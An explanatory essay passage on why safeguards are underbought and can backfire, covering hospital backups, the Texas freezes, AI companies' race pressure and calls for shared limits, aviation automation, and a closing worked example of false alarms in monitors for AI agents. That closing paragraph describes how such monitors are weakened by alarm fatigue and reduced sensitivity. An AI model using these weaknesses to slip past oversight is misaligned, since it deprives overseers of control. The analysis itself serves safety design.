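Spare capacity and second suppliers cost money every year but help only when something fails. Suppose a second record system costs a hospital £100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a total outage from 5% to 1%. An outage would cost the hospital £1 million and its patients another £4 million. On average, the second system would save the hospital £40,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the hospital has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save the hospital and its patients £200,000 a year between them.

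Competition makes it harder to keep failures small. After cold weather disabled power plants in Texas in February 2011, federal regulators recommended better protection against freezing but did not require it. An owner who paid for it would have had higher costs in every mild winter than competitors who did not. Many plants failed in the cold again in 2021.

AI companies have a similar problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 of their employees, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The employees ask the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits, with safeguards required before each step up in capability. An enforceable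 rule that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of slowing down first.

Safeguards can also cause problems, as Perrow warned. The study of 18 aviation incidents that Woods summarises found that automated protection against failures can fail and complicate the crew's response. Pilots could take longer to recognise the danger when the protection missed a fault, or take the wrong action when it gave a false alarm.

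Monitors for AI agents involve the same trade-off. If a monitor checks 100,000 sessions, ten of which are harmful, and it catches 95% of the harmful sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 1,010 alarms. Fewer than ten will be genuine, and staff may start to dismiss alarms. If the developer makes the monitor less sensitive to reduce interruptions, it will miss more harmful sessions.
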